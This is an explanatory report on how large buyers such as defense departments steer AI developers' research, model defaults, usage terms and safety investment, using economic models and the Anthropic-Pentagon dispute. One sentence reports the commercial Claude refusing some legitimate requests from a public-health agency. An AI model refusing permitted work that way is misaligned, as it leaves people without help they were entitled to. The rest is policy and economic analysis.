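# How anchor customers steer which capabilities AI developers build

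## What an anchor customer is and how it can influence a developer

An anchor customer is a large or early buyer whose orders, terms or data a developer plans its work around. The buyer can be a company or a government. In AI, much of the debate is about governments, especially defense departments that buy from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. A buyer with enough influence might change what those companies research, how their models behave for everyone else, and how much they work on safety. Or it might just pay for something the developer was going to build anyway.

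American space law has a stricter version of this idea. The federal procurement rule *Anchor tenancy contracts* defines "anchor tenancy" as an arrangement in which the government agrees to buy enough of a commercial space product or service to make the venture viable. The Journal of Space Commerce applies the phrase "anchor customer" to NASA, which plans to buy access and services from commercially owned space stations rather than own the next one. A frontier AI developer depends less on any one buyer than a space-station start-up does, since it could lose any single agency and keep selling to everyone else. The test for AI therefore has to be looser. A buyer counts as an anchor customer if the developer plans around it, which excludes an agency that takes the standard subscription and asks for nothing special.

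### Customers, investors, grant-makers and regulators

U.S. law distinguishes buying from giving. Under the U.S. Code (2021), an agency uses a procurement contract when its main purpose is to acquire something for the government's own direct benefit or use. The grant provision, in OpenJurist's *31 USC 6304*, covers money for a public purpose when the agency does not expect to be substantially involved in the work. Because a customer has to use what it buys, it has reasons to intervene in the product, while a grant-maker mostly leaves the work alone after paying.

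An investor owns part of the company and gains when its value rises, whoever the customers are. A regulator makes rules for every firm in its jurisdiction, including firms that sell it nothing. Tillipman (2026) points out in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that contracts, unlike statutes, bind only the parties who signed them.

One government can have several of these roles at once. The UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* announced a hardware plan in June 2026 that includes a £150 million advance commitment to buy novel chips, £120 million to help British firms design and test chips, and up to £150 million from the British Business Bank for a venture fund. If a British chip company receives all three kinds of support and then changes its designs, it will be hard to tell which one caused the change.

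### Monopsony, and why AI is not a normal defense market

A monopsony is a market with one main buyer. Defense is the standard example, because almost nobody except a government buys stealth aircraft. Todd Harrison, a defense budget analyst quoted by Government Executive (2014), described the U.S. government as both "sole customer and chief regulator" of its arms industry. Acquisition Talk's *Monopsony, bailouts, and regulations* (2019) reproduces a passage in which Elmer Staats, a former Comptroller General (the head of the federal audit office), noted that the buyer takes the initiative in design and sometimes shields the seller from catastrophic loss or specifies its business practices.

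This power may be weakest over price. A sole buyer can shape a product closely and still pay a lot for it. Acquisition Talk's *Does the DOD have monopsony power in defense markets?* (2019) gives the counterargument that foreign threats and domestic politics largely determine how much the Pentagon buys, and that producers still need incentives to produce it.

General-purpose AI fits this picture badly. Driessnack (2025), in *Defense Market(s)*, treats the Pentagon as a monopsonist for goods unique to defense but warns against extending the comparison to goods that are readily available commercially, with or without customization. Most language models are commercially available in this sense. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, observes that commercial industry is the main funder and developer of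 AI, for civilian uses. Traditional arms makers depend much more on the Pentagon. CSIS's *Why Is the U.S. Defense Industrial Base So Isolated* reports that companies with little or no commercial business held 61 percent of the Pentagon's major programs by value in 2024, up from 6 percent in 1989. Unlike those companies, frontier developers can sell to commercial customers instead, so if a defense department steers them, the size of its purchases is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

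### Six means of influence

A buyer can influence a developer in at least six ways. Most of the examples here come from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, August 2026), a ruling in the suit that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, brought against the Pentagon.

- Money: the Pentagon's July 2025 agreement with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million over two years.
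- Written specifications: in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that contracts for AI services include "any lawful use" language, under which the buyer may use a model for anything the law permits, whatever the developer's own policy says.
- Access to data or secure networks: in fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic that putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department AI platform, would require it to remove all its usage restrictions.
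- The promise of later orders: the British plan sets aside a further £250 million for specialized chips, to be spent as the most promising designs mature.
- Tests and benchmarks: the Pentagon and outside cloud providers evaluate each new Claude model before anyone in the department may use it operationally.
- The threat of exclusion: on February 24, 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses" or lose its business with the department, the department's partners and every other federal agency.

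Some of these let a buyer affect far more money than it spends. A U.S. government page on commercial space, *Advance Funding Commitments*, explains that a "guaranteed" government customer helps companies raise large sums of private capital. Excluding a developer can likewise cost it far more than the buyer would have spent. Anthropic estimated that the Pentagon's measures, which also barred military contractors from dealing with it, would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, many times the agreement's ceiling. Anthropic made this forecast as a litigant, and an injunction stopped the measures before anyone could check it, but the loss would exceed the ceiling even if the forecast were considerably exaggerated.

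It is less clear that a buyer can exclude a developer in its role as a customer. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the government had used sovereign power here, not contractual power. Other buyers may drop a supplier, but they cannot order thousands of other companies to do so. The law remains unsettled. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation, under a different statute, in September 2026, and that Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October. In any case, the size of the threat does not prove that it influenced Anthropic, which refused the terms.

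### Research agenda, product default and terms of use

"The Pentagon changed Claude" could refer to a change in the developer's research agenda, the product default, or the terms of use. The research agenda is the set of problems to which a developer devotes its researchers and computing power. The product default is how a model behaves, and what it declines, when the user changes no settings. The developer sets out the terms of use in a contract or in a usage policy, which contains its written rules on what its models may be used for.

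Claude Gov, Anthropic's line of models for national security agencies, is an example of a developer changing a model's default behavior and attributing the change to its customers. In *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, Anthropic wrote that it built the models on direct feedback from government customers and that they "refuse less when engaging with classified information", meaning that they decline fewer requests involving it. Nextgov/FCW covered the launch in *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025).

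By January 2026, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the usage policy for the Pentagon's platform partners had fewer restrictions than the commercial one and permitted offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these two prohibitions and could not see the department's prompts. A model can therefore comply with a request that violates the terms.

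A contract can also permit uses that the product blocks, in which case someone who read only the contract would misjudge what the product does. OpenAI's 2026 agreement with the Pentagon pairs an "any lawful use" standard with filters and monitoring that OpenAI says it will run itself. Tillipman finds no clear answer to which provision controls if those filters block a lawful use.

When a developer changes a default for one buyer, other buyers don't automatically get the change. Anthropic had loosened some restrictions for the intelligence agencies, but in 2025 the ordinary commercial Claude still refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public-health agency. Anthropic and its partners then had to resolve the problem.

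The research agenda is harder to observe than either of the others. Getting a model to refuse less on classified documents might take a few people a few weeks, or it might take a serious research program. Anthropic also announced better handling of languages and cybersecurity data, but gave no figures for the effort involved. To show that the agenda changed, one would have to compare hiring, computing budgets, internal plans or publications from before and after the buyer arrived. A developer might also redirect its researchers in the hope of a contract it never gets, in which case its agenda would change without any new terms.

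### Four kinds of safety work

"Safety" also needs defining, because the word covers kinds of work that have little in common. Alignment and oversight research aims to make models pursue what people intend and to let people check and correct them. Reliability testing measures how often a model fails at a task and under what conditions. Safeguards against misuse (filters, monitoring, trained refusals) hinder users who want to do harm. Security protects models, data and computer systems from theft and tampering.

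A single buyer can push different kinds of safety work in different directions. To meet the Pentagon's security demands, Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting to get a Top Secret facility clearance, and Claude received the highest cloud-security certifications for unclassified and controlled information. The department's evaluations before each deployment add testing, although Anthropic neither performs nor supervises them. But safeguards against misuse are weaker in Claude Gov. The commercial Claude has systems that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene, whereas Claude Gov's monitor only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. None of this concerns how much alignment research Anthropic does.

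So in this case, the claim that government work crowded out safety would be clearly wrong about security and at least arguable about safeguards. The claim about safeguards would still need care, because a weaker monitor in one product does not mean that fewer people at the company work on monitors. Buyers also pay for safety work directly. In August 2026, the UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* included a challenge, run with the National Cyber Security Centre, for technology that tests the security and resilience of AI agents.

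### Crowding in and crowding out

A buyer's spending crowds in another kind of work when it increases that work, and crowds it out when it reduces it. Crowding out can happen because both kinds need the same scarce engineers or computers, or because the buyer's money replaces money the developer would have spent itself. For example, CSIS reports that defense companies keep their internal research spending low because they know the Pentagon will cover most development costs for the weapons it wants. Crowding in can happen when one kind of work produces tools or data for the other, or when a contract reassures other funders. The UK government uses the term in that last sense for the private investment it expects its chip fund to attract, though this is so far only a forecast in a press release.

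The definition is based on amounts, and a falling share is easy to mistake for a falling amount. Imagine a developer with 100 researchers, 20 of them working on safety. A large contract lets it hire 50 more, of whom 5 work on safety. The safety share drops from 20 percent to about 17 percent, but the number of safety researchers rises to 25, which looks like crowding in. If the developer would have hired ten safety researchers out of its ordinary revenue without the contract, it would have had 30, so the contract crowded out five, even though the actual staff list is the same.

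### The counterfactual problem

Only one of those histories ever happens, so almost every claim about anchor customers is difficult to settle. A developer may already have been heading where the buyer wanted. Buyers also choose developers that suit them, sometimes as a matter of policy, which makes their influence harder to isolate. Under *Anchor tenancy contracts*, NASA may sign a multi-year deal only if the venture has other identified or potential customers, has private capital at risk, and does not depend on the government for its long-term survival. These conditions are sensible protections for taxpayers, but they also select companies that had a fair chance of succeeding anyway. The British AI competition is similarly aimed at technology that has already moved beyond early research.

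Developers also choose their customers. Bowne's thesis examines why commercial AI firms decide to work with the Pentagon or stay away, and CSIS notes that many firms avoid bidding when they fear that the requirements do not match what they mean to offer. A survey of the Pentagon's AI suppliers would therefore find them well matched to its wishes even if the Pentagon had never influenced any of them. A study could also underestimate buyers' influence if it checked only whether they got what they asked for. In a review of its own support for commercial space, NASA found that some capabilities came out of contracts as a "serendipitous by-product".

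Some kinds of evidence handle this problem better than others. Economists who work on directed technical change, the theory of why research goes toward some technologies and not others, avoid it by assumption. They vary demand in their models and hold everything else fixed, which lets them predict the direction of an effect but not measure it. Statisticians who study procurement can look for changes in spending whose causes are unrelated to the seller, such as a war or a budget cut, or compare firms that won a contract with similar firms that did not. They can also follow individual state-backed AI firms and researchers over time, though this will not show whether a firm or researcher was already changing course.

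Historians of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and of Project Maven, the Pentagon's program for applying AI to drone footage, can establish what people were building before the money came. Company accounts show how much a buyer pays, and so how much a developer stands to lose in direct sales, but they reveal little about the buyer's other means of influence. The Pentagon's recent contracts are unusual because they involve an open quarrel between buyer and developer. When the two visibly want different things and one then changes position, prior agreement cannot explain the change. Researchers can also use successive model versions and usage policies to compare what a developer gives its large buyer with what it gives everyone else in the same month.

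## What economic theory predicts about the direction of research

Economists explain the direction of research with the theory of directed technical change, which goes back to John Hicks. He argued in 1932 that when an input becomes expensive, people invent ways to use less of it. Daron Acemoglu gave the theory its modern form. His paper *Directed Technical Change* (2002) presents a small model in which inventors choose between two lines of work by comparing what each would earn them. A large order changes what an invention earns, so the model offers at least a first guess about how an anchor customer affects research.

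### What an inventor earns

The economy in the model has two product lines, each with its own workers and machines. Machines for one line are no use in the other. In AI terms, line 1 could be coding tools for programmers and line 2 could be analysis tools for intelligence officers. Whoever invents a new machine has a monopoly on it and earns a margin on every copy.

Sales depend on how much the users can afford and on how many users there are. Workers whose product fetches a high price buy more machines, and a line with more workers has more people to sell to. The profit from a new machine in line 2, relative to one in line 1, is therefore

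π₂/π₁ = (p₂/p₁)^(1/β) × (L₂/L₁)

where p is the price of each product, L is the number of workers who make it, and β is the workers' share of its value. The price term is the price effect, which draws inventors toward whatever is scarce and expensive. The term in L is the market-size effect, which draws them toward whatever has the most users.

These effects often pull against each other. If the number of intelligence officers doubles, their tools have twice as many users, but the officers also produce more analysis, and its price falls. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two groups of workers, σ, which measures how easily the economy can replace one group's work with the other's. (Formally, it is the percentage change in the relative quantities used when their relative price changes by 1 percent.) Working out the prices and putting them back into the formula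 gives

π₂/π₁ = (γ₂/γ₁)^(ε/σ) × (N₂/N₁)^(−1/σ) × (L₂/L₁)^((σ−1)/σ)

Here γ is the weight of each product in final demand, N is the range of machines each line already has, and ε is the elasticity of substitution between the products themselves. If σ is 2, doubling the users of line 2 cuts the price term to 0.71 of its earlier value and doubles the market-size term, so line 2's relative profit rises by 41 percent. If σ is 0.5, the same doubling cuts the price term to a quarter, so line 2's relative profit halves and inventors shift to line 1.

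An anchor customer's effect on research depends on whether it raises L or γ. A government that hires more analysts raises L, and the effect on research could go either way. A government that wants more analysis and will pay for it raises γ, and the exponent on γ is always positive. Its orders raise both price and quantity, so the two effects no longer conflict. On this theory, a large order should always attract some research, but it remains open how much it attracts and who loses research as a result.

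Pharmaceutical research provides some of the best evidence for the market-size effect. *Distorted Innovation* (Acemoglu 2023) reviews a 2004 study by Acemoglu and Joshua Linn that used the aging of the baby boomers to trace changes in demand for different drugs. A 1 percent larger market was associated with about 4 percent more new non-generic drugs. Another 2004 study, by Amy Finkelstein, examined policies that enlarged the market for particular vaccines, such as the 1991 recommendation to vaccinate all American infants against hepatitis B. Clinical trials of the affected vaccines became about two and a half times as likely, but Finkelstein found no rise in patents. Acemoglu suggests that the underlying knowledge may already have existed. So a buyer may speed up the development of products based on existing knowledge without changing what scientists study. In AI, that would mean a new product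 without a new research agenda.

### Path dependence

In the formula above, progress in a line makes further progress there less profitable, because it lowers the price of the line's product. Path dependence works in the opposite direction. Past work leaves behind tools, data and people who know the problem, which make the next advance cheaper. In *Distorted Innovation*, Acemoglu writes the rate of progress in line 2 as

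new machines per year = η₂ × N₂^((1+δ)/2) × N₁^((1−δ)/2) × S₂

where S₂ is the number of scientists on the line, η₂ is their productivity, and δ is the strength of path dependence. At δ = 0, past advances in either line help both equally. As δ approaches 1, past advances help only their own line.

In the long run, the ratio of the two technologies is proportional to relative market size raised to the power (σ−1)/(1−δσ), where δ measures path dependence. If σ is 2, doubling the users of line 2 doubles its technology relative to line 1 when δ is 0 and quadruples it when δ is 0.25. Once δ passes 1/σ (here 0.5), all research ends up in a single line from almost any starting point.

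Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, applied a version with complete path dependence to clean and dirty energy. Their formula for relative profit includes a third force, the "direct productivity effect", which favors the line that was further ahead the year before. When the two kinds of energy are substitutes, researchers left to themselves keep improving the dirty kind because it starts out ahead, and the gap widens. A temporary subsidy for clean research can reverse this, because once clean technology has advanced far enough, researchers keep working on it without the subsidy. Delaying the subsidy lets the gap widen, so it takes longer to close.

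An anchor customer can have the same effect as the subsidy. In *Nuclear Power Reactors*, Cowan (1990) studied why light-water reactors dominate the market for power reactors although experts considered them inferior to other designs. Cowan attributes this largely to early adoption and heavy development by the US Navy, which wanted the reactors for submarines and was never going to buy most of the world's supply. It is hard to be sure that a rival design would have turned out better, since none had the same head start.

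The car industry provides more systematic evidence. In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, Aghion and colleagues (2016) sorted car-related patents from 80 countries into clean (electric, hybrid, hydrogen) and dirty (internal combustion). Firms facing higher fuel prices patented more clean technology and less dirty technology. Firms also tended to continue patenting whichever kind they had patented before.

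The degree of path dependence between an AI developer's lines of work is unclear. Its products mostly share one underlying model, so a better training method helps all of them, which suggests weak path dependence (a low δ). But software for a classified network, or skill with one unusual kind of sensor data, may help only the line of work that needed it. If so, early orders should have lasting effects on specialized tools and much weaker effects on general-purpose models.

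### Adding a dominant buyer

In Acemoglu's model, no single customer can affect prices, and inventors take market conditions as given. A dominant buyer, however, can bargain down the price, which reduces the profit that attracts research. Profit is the margin per unit multiplied by the quantity sold. If a buyer doubles its order but bargains the developer's margin down from 40 percent of cost to 20 percent, the developer earns the same profit as before, so the model predicts no extra research.

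Margins seem to influence research, though Acemoglu knew of only one relevant study when he wrote *Distorted Innovation*, by Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams (2015). Patents last for a fixed term, so a cancer drug that takes many years to test has less time left to earn money. Late-stage treatments are quicker to test, which makes them more lucrative than early-stage treatments or prevention. Budish and colleagues found that research tilts strongly toward late-stage treatment.

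Bargaining also creates a problem because a developer often has to do the work before it knows what the buyer will pay. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider selling to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The provider decides how much safety training to do before the firms bargain over their fees. Each firm can add safety training of its own before competing for consumers. Tsoy finds that the provider may invest less in safety than would maximize the industry's profit, because the fees do not fully compensate it for the training's value to buyers. As a simplified illustration, if better safety training is worth $10 million to buyers and bargaining gives the provider half of that, the provider will spend at most $5 million on it. A buyer can reduce this problem by committing to a price in advance, as the British government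 plans to do for chips.

How the buyer awards its contracts may matter too. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by the economist Li Gan, summarizes several models of AI races. In one, by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues (2016), a larger reward for arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe. A huge contract that only one developer can win resembles such a reward. But dividing orders among several developers isn't clearly better. In a 2026 model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, splitting the industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources from safety toward speed.

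### A worked example

A hypothetical developer has 1,000 researchers and three lines of work, with demand weights of 6 for commercial products, 3 for one large buyer's line, and 1 for safety. Each line's value is its weight multiplied by the square root of the number of researchers on it, so a line needs four times as many researchers to double its value.

The developer does best when one more researcher would add the same value to every line. An extra researcher adds weight/(2√staff) to a line's value, so the square root of each line's staff has to be proportional to its weight. Staff therefore divide in proportion to the squared weights, 36 to 9 to 1, and safety gets 1,000/46, or about 22 people. Acemoglu's formula gives the same division when ε is 2, there is no path dependence, and the lines are otherwise alike.

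Now the buyer doubles its demand, so its weight goes from 3 to 6.

| Case | Commercial | Buyer's line | Safety | Total staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new order | 783 | 196 | 22 | 1,000 |
| Headcount fixed | 493 | 493 | 14 | 1,000 |
| Pay must rise to attract more people | 575 | 575 | 16 | 1,166 |
| Free hiring at the same wage | 783 | 783 | 22 | 1,587 |
| Headcount fixed, safety weight rises to 1.5 | 485 | 485 | 30 | 1,000 |

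With a fixed headcount, the safety team loses more than a third of its people because the buyer's line has become a better use of their time, not because anyone has turned against safety. If the developer can hire unlimited researchers at the old wage, it grows to about 1,590 people and the safety team stays the same size. The middle case assumes that a 10 percent rise in pay attracts about 10 percent more researchers. Pay then rises by 17 percent and the safety team shrinks to 16 people, which is much closer to the result with a fixed headcount than to the result with unlimited hiring.

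In the last row, the buyer's demand also makes safety more valuable, for example because the buyer insists on reliability. Safety staff rise to 30 even though total headcount is fixed. The break-even weight is about 1.26, so an order that doubles the buyer's demand has to raise the demand for safety by about 26 percent to keep the safety team at its old size.

These numbers depend heavily on the assumption of square-root returns. With cube-root returns, which diminish faster, safety would start at 48 people and fall to 33, a loss of about 31 percent instead of 37.

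Because of path dependence, a temporary order can permanently change how researchers are allocated. Suppose work on the large order makes researchers on the buyer's line more productive, raising the line's effective weight from 6 to 7. The number of people working on safety then falls further, to under 12. If the buyer later cuts its orders back to the old level, the line's effective weight drops to 3.5 instead of 3, and the number working on safety recovers only to about 20.

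The outcome in the example depends on whether a developer's resources are fixed, and there is some historical evidence for both answers. *Distorted Innovation* describes a study by Richard Newell, Adam Jaffe and Robert Stavins (1999) of air conditioners and water heaters in Sears catalogs from 1958 to 1993. When energy prices rose, new models became more energy-efficient, but there was no significant effect on the overall amount of technical progress. This is what one would expect if a fixed group of engineers had changed what they worked on. W. Walker Hanlon (2015) found a different pattern in Britain during the American Civil War, when the Union blockade cut off American cotton and spinners needed machines that could handle Indian cotton. Spinning patents surged, while the number of patents outside textiles did not change. The extra inventive effort apparently didn't come from neighboring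 fields, although patent counts are a crude way to detect this. For AI, economists can also look at researchers' wages, which should rise if a buyer's spending increases demand for a fixed supply of talent.

Computing power may be a tighter limit than people. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a developer that divides its chips among capability research, safety research and customers. He quotes a filing in which Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool", and notes that demand for it has historically exceeded capacity. Gan starts with 50 percent of the chips for capability research, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers. If a new buyer raised the customers' share to 50 percent and both kinds of research shrank proportionally, safety would fall to about 4.5 percent.

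Capability research would lose chips as well. In Gan's baseline, the pace of this research varies with the square root of its computing power, so it would slow by about 5 percent. A customer that uses a lot of chips could therefore slow the frontier temporarily, the reverse of the usual worry. But Gan assumes that total computing power doubles every six months. Six months later, a 4.5 percent share would provide about 80 percent more computing power than the original 5 percent did, and the buyer's payments might have helped fund the increase.

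### Economies of scope

Work for an anchor customer can also help a developer build products for other buyers. These economies of scope arise when something the developer obtains for one product, such as data, is also useful for another. Government data is the usual example in AI, and economists have tested for the effect in firms with state contracts.

Because the safety team in the example is so small, a weak spillover from the buyer's line could offset its losses. With a fixed headcount, the buyer's line gains 297 researchers and safety loses 8. Total safety knowledge stays level if every 37 researchers added to the buyer's line produce as much of it as one safety researcher. That seems plausible for security, where engineers who protect one customer's copy of a model learn how to protect the others. It seems less likely for alignment research, unless the buyer's work involves watching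 and correcting models in unfamiliar situations.

The spillover could equally go to the commercial line. If the buyer's data makes commercial products 10 percent more valuable, the weights become 6.6, 6 and 1, and safety drops to about 12 people instead of 14. So a contract with large economies of scope can be worse for safety than one with none.

Tsoy distinguishes between safety training by the provider, which improves the model for every buyer, and safety training by a firm, which helps only that firm. Because the firm's data fits its own task better, Tsoy treats each example the firm collects as more effective than one from the provider. A buyer that wants one narrow problem fixed would probably rather pay to fix it in its own copy, but the model's other users would be better off if the buyer paid the provider to fix it in the shared model.

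Safety research can also produce economies of scope. In some of the cases Gan considers, it advances capability too, which gives a profit-seeking developer another reason to do it. But this makes the work less purely protective, because dangerous capabilities arrive sooner.

### What the buyer can measure

A buyer decides what to pay for as well as how much to pay, and it can reward only what it can observe. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied contracts in which one party, the principal, pays another, the agent, to do several tasks. One of their examples is paying teachers according to students' test scores. Critics of that policy argued that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

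In the model, the agent chooses how much effort to put into each task, and the principal pays a fixed sum plus a rate, a, for each unit of measured performance. When the principal can measure task 1 but not task 2, the best rate is

a = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + r × v × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the principal of a little more effort on tasks 1 and 2. The C terms describe how the agent's costs rise with effort, and C₁₂ is positive when work on one task makes the other harder. The agent's risk aversion is r, and the measurement noise is v.

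If the agent doesn't mind risk, the denominator is 1. Suppose both tasks are worth 1. If they compete for the agent's time and C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.5, the principal should pay a rate of 0.5, half of what the measured task is worth, because a higher rate would pull too much effort away from the other task. If the tasks help each other and the ratio is −0.5, the best rate is 1.5. If the tasks compete with a ratio of 0.5 but the unmeasured one is worth 3, the best rate is −0.5, so the principal should penalize measured performance.

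Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract has no performance pay when the job is worthless without the unmeasured task. The proof assumes that the agent will do a certain amount of work for a flat fee and will divide it among tasks as the principal asks. They use the result to explain why homeowners rarely offer builders a bonus for finishing a remodel on time, even though delays are common and miserable. A builder who hurried to earn the bonus would skimp on care and attention to detail.

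An AI buyer can measure accuracy on a test set, response time, and whether a system meets a security standard. It can also count how often a model declines a legitimate request, but it will rarely see the harm that a refusal prevented. It is hardest to measure whether a model would behave well in a situation that nobody has tested. If a contract rewards measured performance, the theory predicts that developers will put more effort into reliability testing, certified security and reducing refusals, and will neglect alignment research.

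This prediction applies only when the tasks compete for the same people and chips. Otherwise, a bonus for one does little damage to the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that the principal should put the easily measured tasks in one job and the hard-to-measure ones in another. A developer can do something similar by putting alignment researchers on a separate team whose budget doesn't depend on the contract. This would stop individual researchers from shifting to work on whatever the buyer rewards, but the developer could still cut the whole team.

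### A separate version for the buyer

Developers can also avoid the conflict between customers by selling a large buyer its own version. Suppose the buyer would pay $30 million more for a model that declines fewer requests, and a separate version would cost $10 million to build and maintain. If changing the model for everyone would lose the developer $50 million in business from other customers, it should make the separate version and keep $20 million. If the loss would be only $5 million, the developer does better by changing the model for everyone. If the loss would be $50 million and a separate version would cost $40 million, the developer should turn the buyer down.

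A large order may change nothing for other users, and a fairly small one may change the model for everyone because other customers don't care much about the change. Adapting an existing model for one customer costs far less than training a new one, which suggests that developers will often make separate versions when customers disagree, as Anthropic appears to have done with Claude Gov.

Versioning protects the default product better than it protects the research agenda. If the developer's staff is fixed, the engineers who build the buyer's version have to come from other lines of work. Separate versions also reduce economies of scope, because an improvement the buyer pays for in its own version, such as better monitoring, takes extra work to bring into the others.

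### When safety work rises or falls

The theory predicts less safety work when researchers or chips are scarce, the buyer adds little to the demand for safety, and the work it pays for produces little that safety researchers can use. It predicts more when the developer can expand, the buyer's own requirements raise the value of safety, or the spillovers to safety research are large enough. If the developer can hire freely and there are no spillovers, the buyer affects the safety team only by changing the demand for safety.

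A small buyer can do very little to crowd out safety work by competing for staff. If the buyer in the example has a weight of 0.3 instead of 3, it accounts for about 4 percent of total demand. When it doubles its orders, the safety team shrinks by less than 1 percent, and the demand for safety has to rise by only 0.4 percent to make up for it. A small buyer is therefore much more likely to affect safety work, if at all, through its requirements than through its spending.

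The direction of the effect also depends on whether buyers treat safety and capability as complements or substitutes. Acemoglu and colleagues show that research goes to the more advanced of two inputs when they are substitutes and to the less advanced one when they are complements. If a hospital or an army won't deploy a more powerful model until it is also more reliable, every gain in capability makes reliability scarcer and more valuable, and developers should assign more researchers to it. If buyers will accept a less reliable model because it is more capable, developers have less reason to improve reliability.

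Reliability and security are probably complements to capability for most large buyers, since an unreliable or stolen model seriously harms the buyer. But some buyers see misuse safeguards as an obstacle and would pay to have fewer. Much of the benefit of alignment research goes to people who are not customers.

Acemoglu's *Distorted Innovation* shows how much unpriced harms can matter. Suppose two lines earn the same margin, but one does unpriced harm equal to 20 percent of what its technology contributes to output. With σ at 2 and no path dependence, the socially optimal ratio of the harmful technology to the other is 64 percent of the ratio the market produces. With path dependence, at a δ of 0.25, it falls to 41 percent because path dependence magnifies the distortion. A government buyer could correct some of this distortion by paying for safety that private customers won't fund, or worsen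 it by adding its own demand to the harmful line.

Other work on AI firms also distinguishes ordinary accidents from catastrophes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead to considerable safety investment for many types of accident, but that frontier companies are neglecting research on catastrophic tail risks. In Tsoy's model, which covers only lower-impact errors, competition among the firms that buy the AI model generally pushes them to invest more in safety than would maximize their joint profit. Neither gives much reason to expect customers to pay for protection against a disaster that has never happened and would mostly hurt other people.

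### What the theory leaves out

The inventors in Acemoglu's model pursue profit and know which research will earn it. In practice, researchers also follow fashions and build reputations, and *Distorted Innovation* treats this as an important omission. Acemoglu suggests representing these influences roughly, by letting the market misjudge η, the productivity of research in each line. He argues that AI research has leaned too far toward automation because many researchers prize matching human performance. A prestigious buyer might change what researchers find exciting, and this could matter more than the money it spends, but the model cannot predict when that would happen.

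Threats are harder to add to the model because it takes demand for each line as given, whereas a threat makes demand for one line depend on how the developer behaves in another. In the worked example, losing the original buyer altogether would cost the developer about 10 percent of the total value of its work. If the buyer could also drive away a third of the commercial demand, the loss would be about 39 percent. But this calculation shows only how much the developer would lose by refusing. Anthropic accepted that loss when it turned down the Pentagon's terms, a choice that would be hard to explain by profit-seeking alone unless the company expected to win in court or to gain customers by refusing.

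Law can also change the direction of research even when demand stays the same. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, models two research paths, one of which may turn out to be harmful, and finds that making developers liable for harm afterward works better in many scenarios than restricting the research beforehand. The same contract could therefore lead to different research depending on who is liable for harm.

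In the model, researchers go wherever the pay is best and have no opinion about the customer. A higher wage can represent mild reluctance. If the developer in the example can hire freely but has to pay 20 percent more to people on the buyer's line, the doubled order supports about 540 researchers there instead of 783. But a wage premium is a poor description of a petition or a mass resignation, where the staff who object may try to stop the work altogether.

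## Statistical studies of defense and public buyers

Economists have tested parts of this theory on decades of military and other public spending. The counterfactual problem can bias their results in either direction. If a ministry funds aerospace research because the industry is booming, private research will rise along with public funding even if the funding didn't cause the increase. If it funds struggling industries, the funding can look ineffective even when it helps. The reliability of a result therefore depends largely on how the study dealt with this problem.

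### Public money and private research

In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025) asked whether government-funded research and development (R&D) leads companies to spend more or less of their own money on R&D. They used data for 26 industries in 26 countries from 1987 to 2009, plus a French survey of individual firms.

Their solution was an instrumental variable, which is something that changes government funding for reasons unrelated to an industry's prospects, and that affects private research only through that funding. Wars, terrorist attacks and changes of government all move defense budgets, and the effect on aerospace is much larger than the effect on textiles. For each industry, country and year, Moretti and colleagues therefore calculated

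predicted defense R&D = industry's share of defense R&D the year before × country's total defense R&D

If aerospace had a 40 percent share of the budget and a war added $1 billion, predicted aerospace funding would rise by $400 million, whatever the government actually gave the industry. The shares come from American and French data, weighted by how closely each country's patents resemble those of the United States and France. This keeps most governments' favoritism toward particular domestic industries out of the calculation.

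When predicted defense R&D rises by 10 percent, total government R&D funding for the industry rises by about 1 percent, and private R&D by about half a percent. The main result is the ratio of these two increases, which implies that 10 percent more government-funded R&D brings 5 to 6 percent more private R&D. The French industry data give a smaller figure, about 3.5 percent. The main estimate implies that $3.0 billion of defense R&D in American aerospace in 2002 brought in another $1.9 billion of private R&D, or 64 cents per dollar. One possible reason private R&D rises is that the government pays for laboratories and training that firms can reuse on their own projects.

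A war also makes firms expect bigger weapons orders, and they might do more research for that reason alone. To check, Moretti and colleagues replaced R&D funding with other defense purchases, and with military wages. Neither predicted private R&D, though this doesn't completely rule out an effect of expected demand. The instrument also becomes too weak to use once they control for anything that affected a whole country in a given year, so the result depends heavily on differences between countries' defense budgets.

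That check suggests that paying for research drives more research, while large orders for finished products don't. But defense purchases include low-tech goods such as boots and fuel, so the effect may depend on what is bought. In *Does the Technological Content of Government Demand Matter for Private R&D?*, Slavtchev and Wiederhold studied federal purchases in US states from 1999 to 2009, excluding R&D contracts. They estimate that each dollar of purchases shifted from low-tech to high-tech industries brings 21 cents of additional private R&D.

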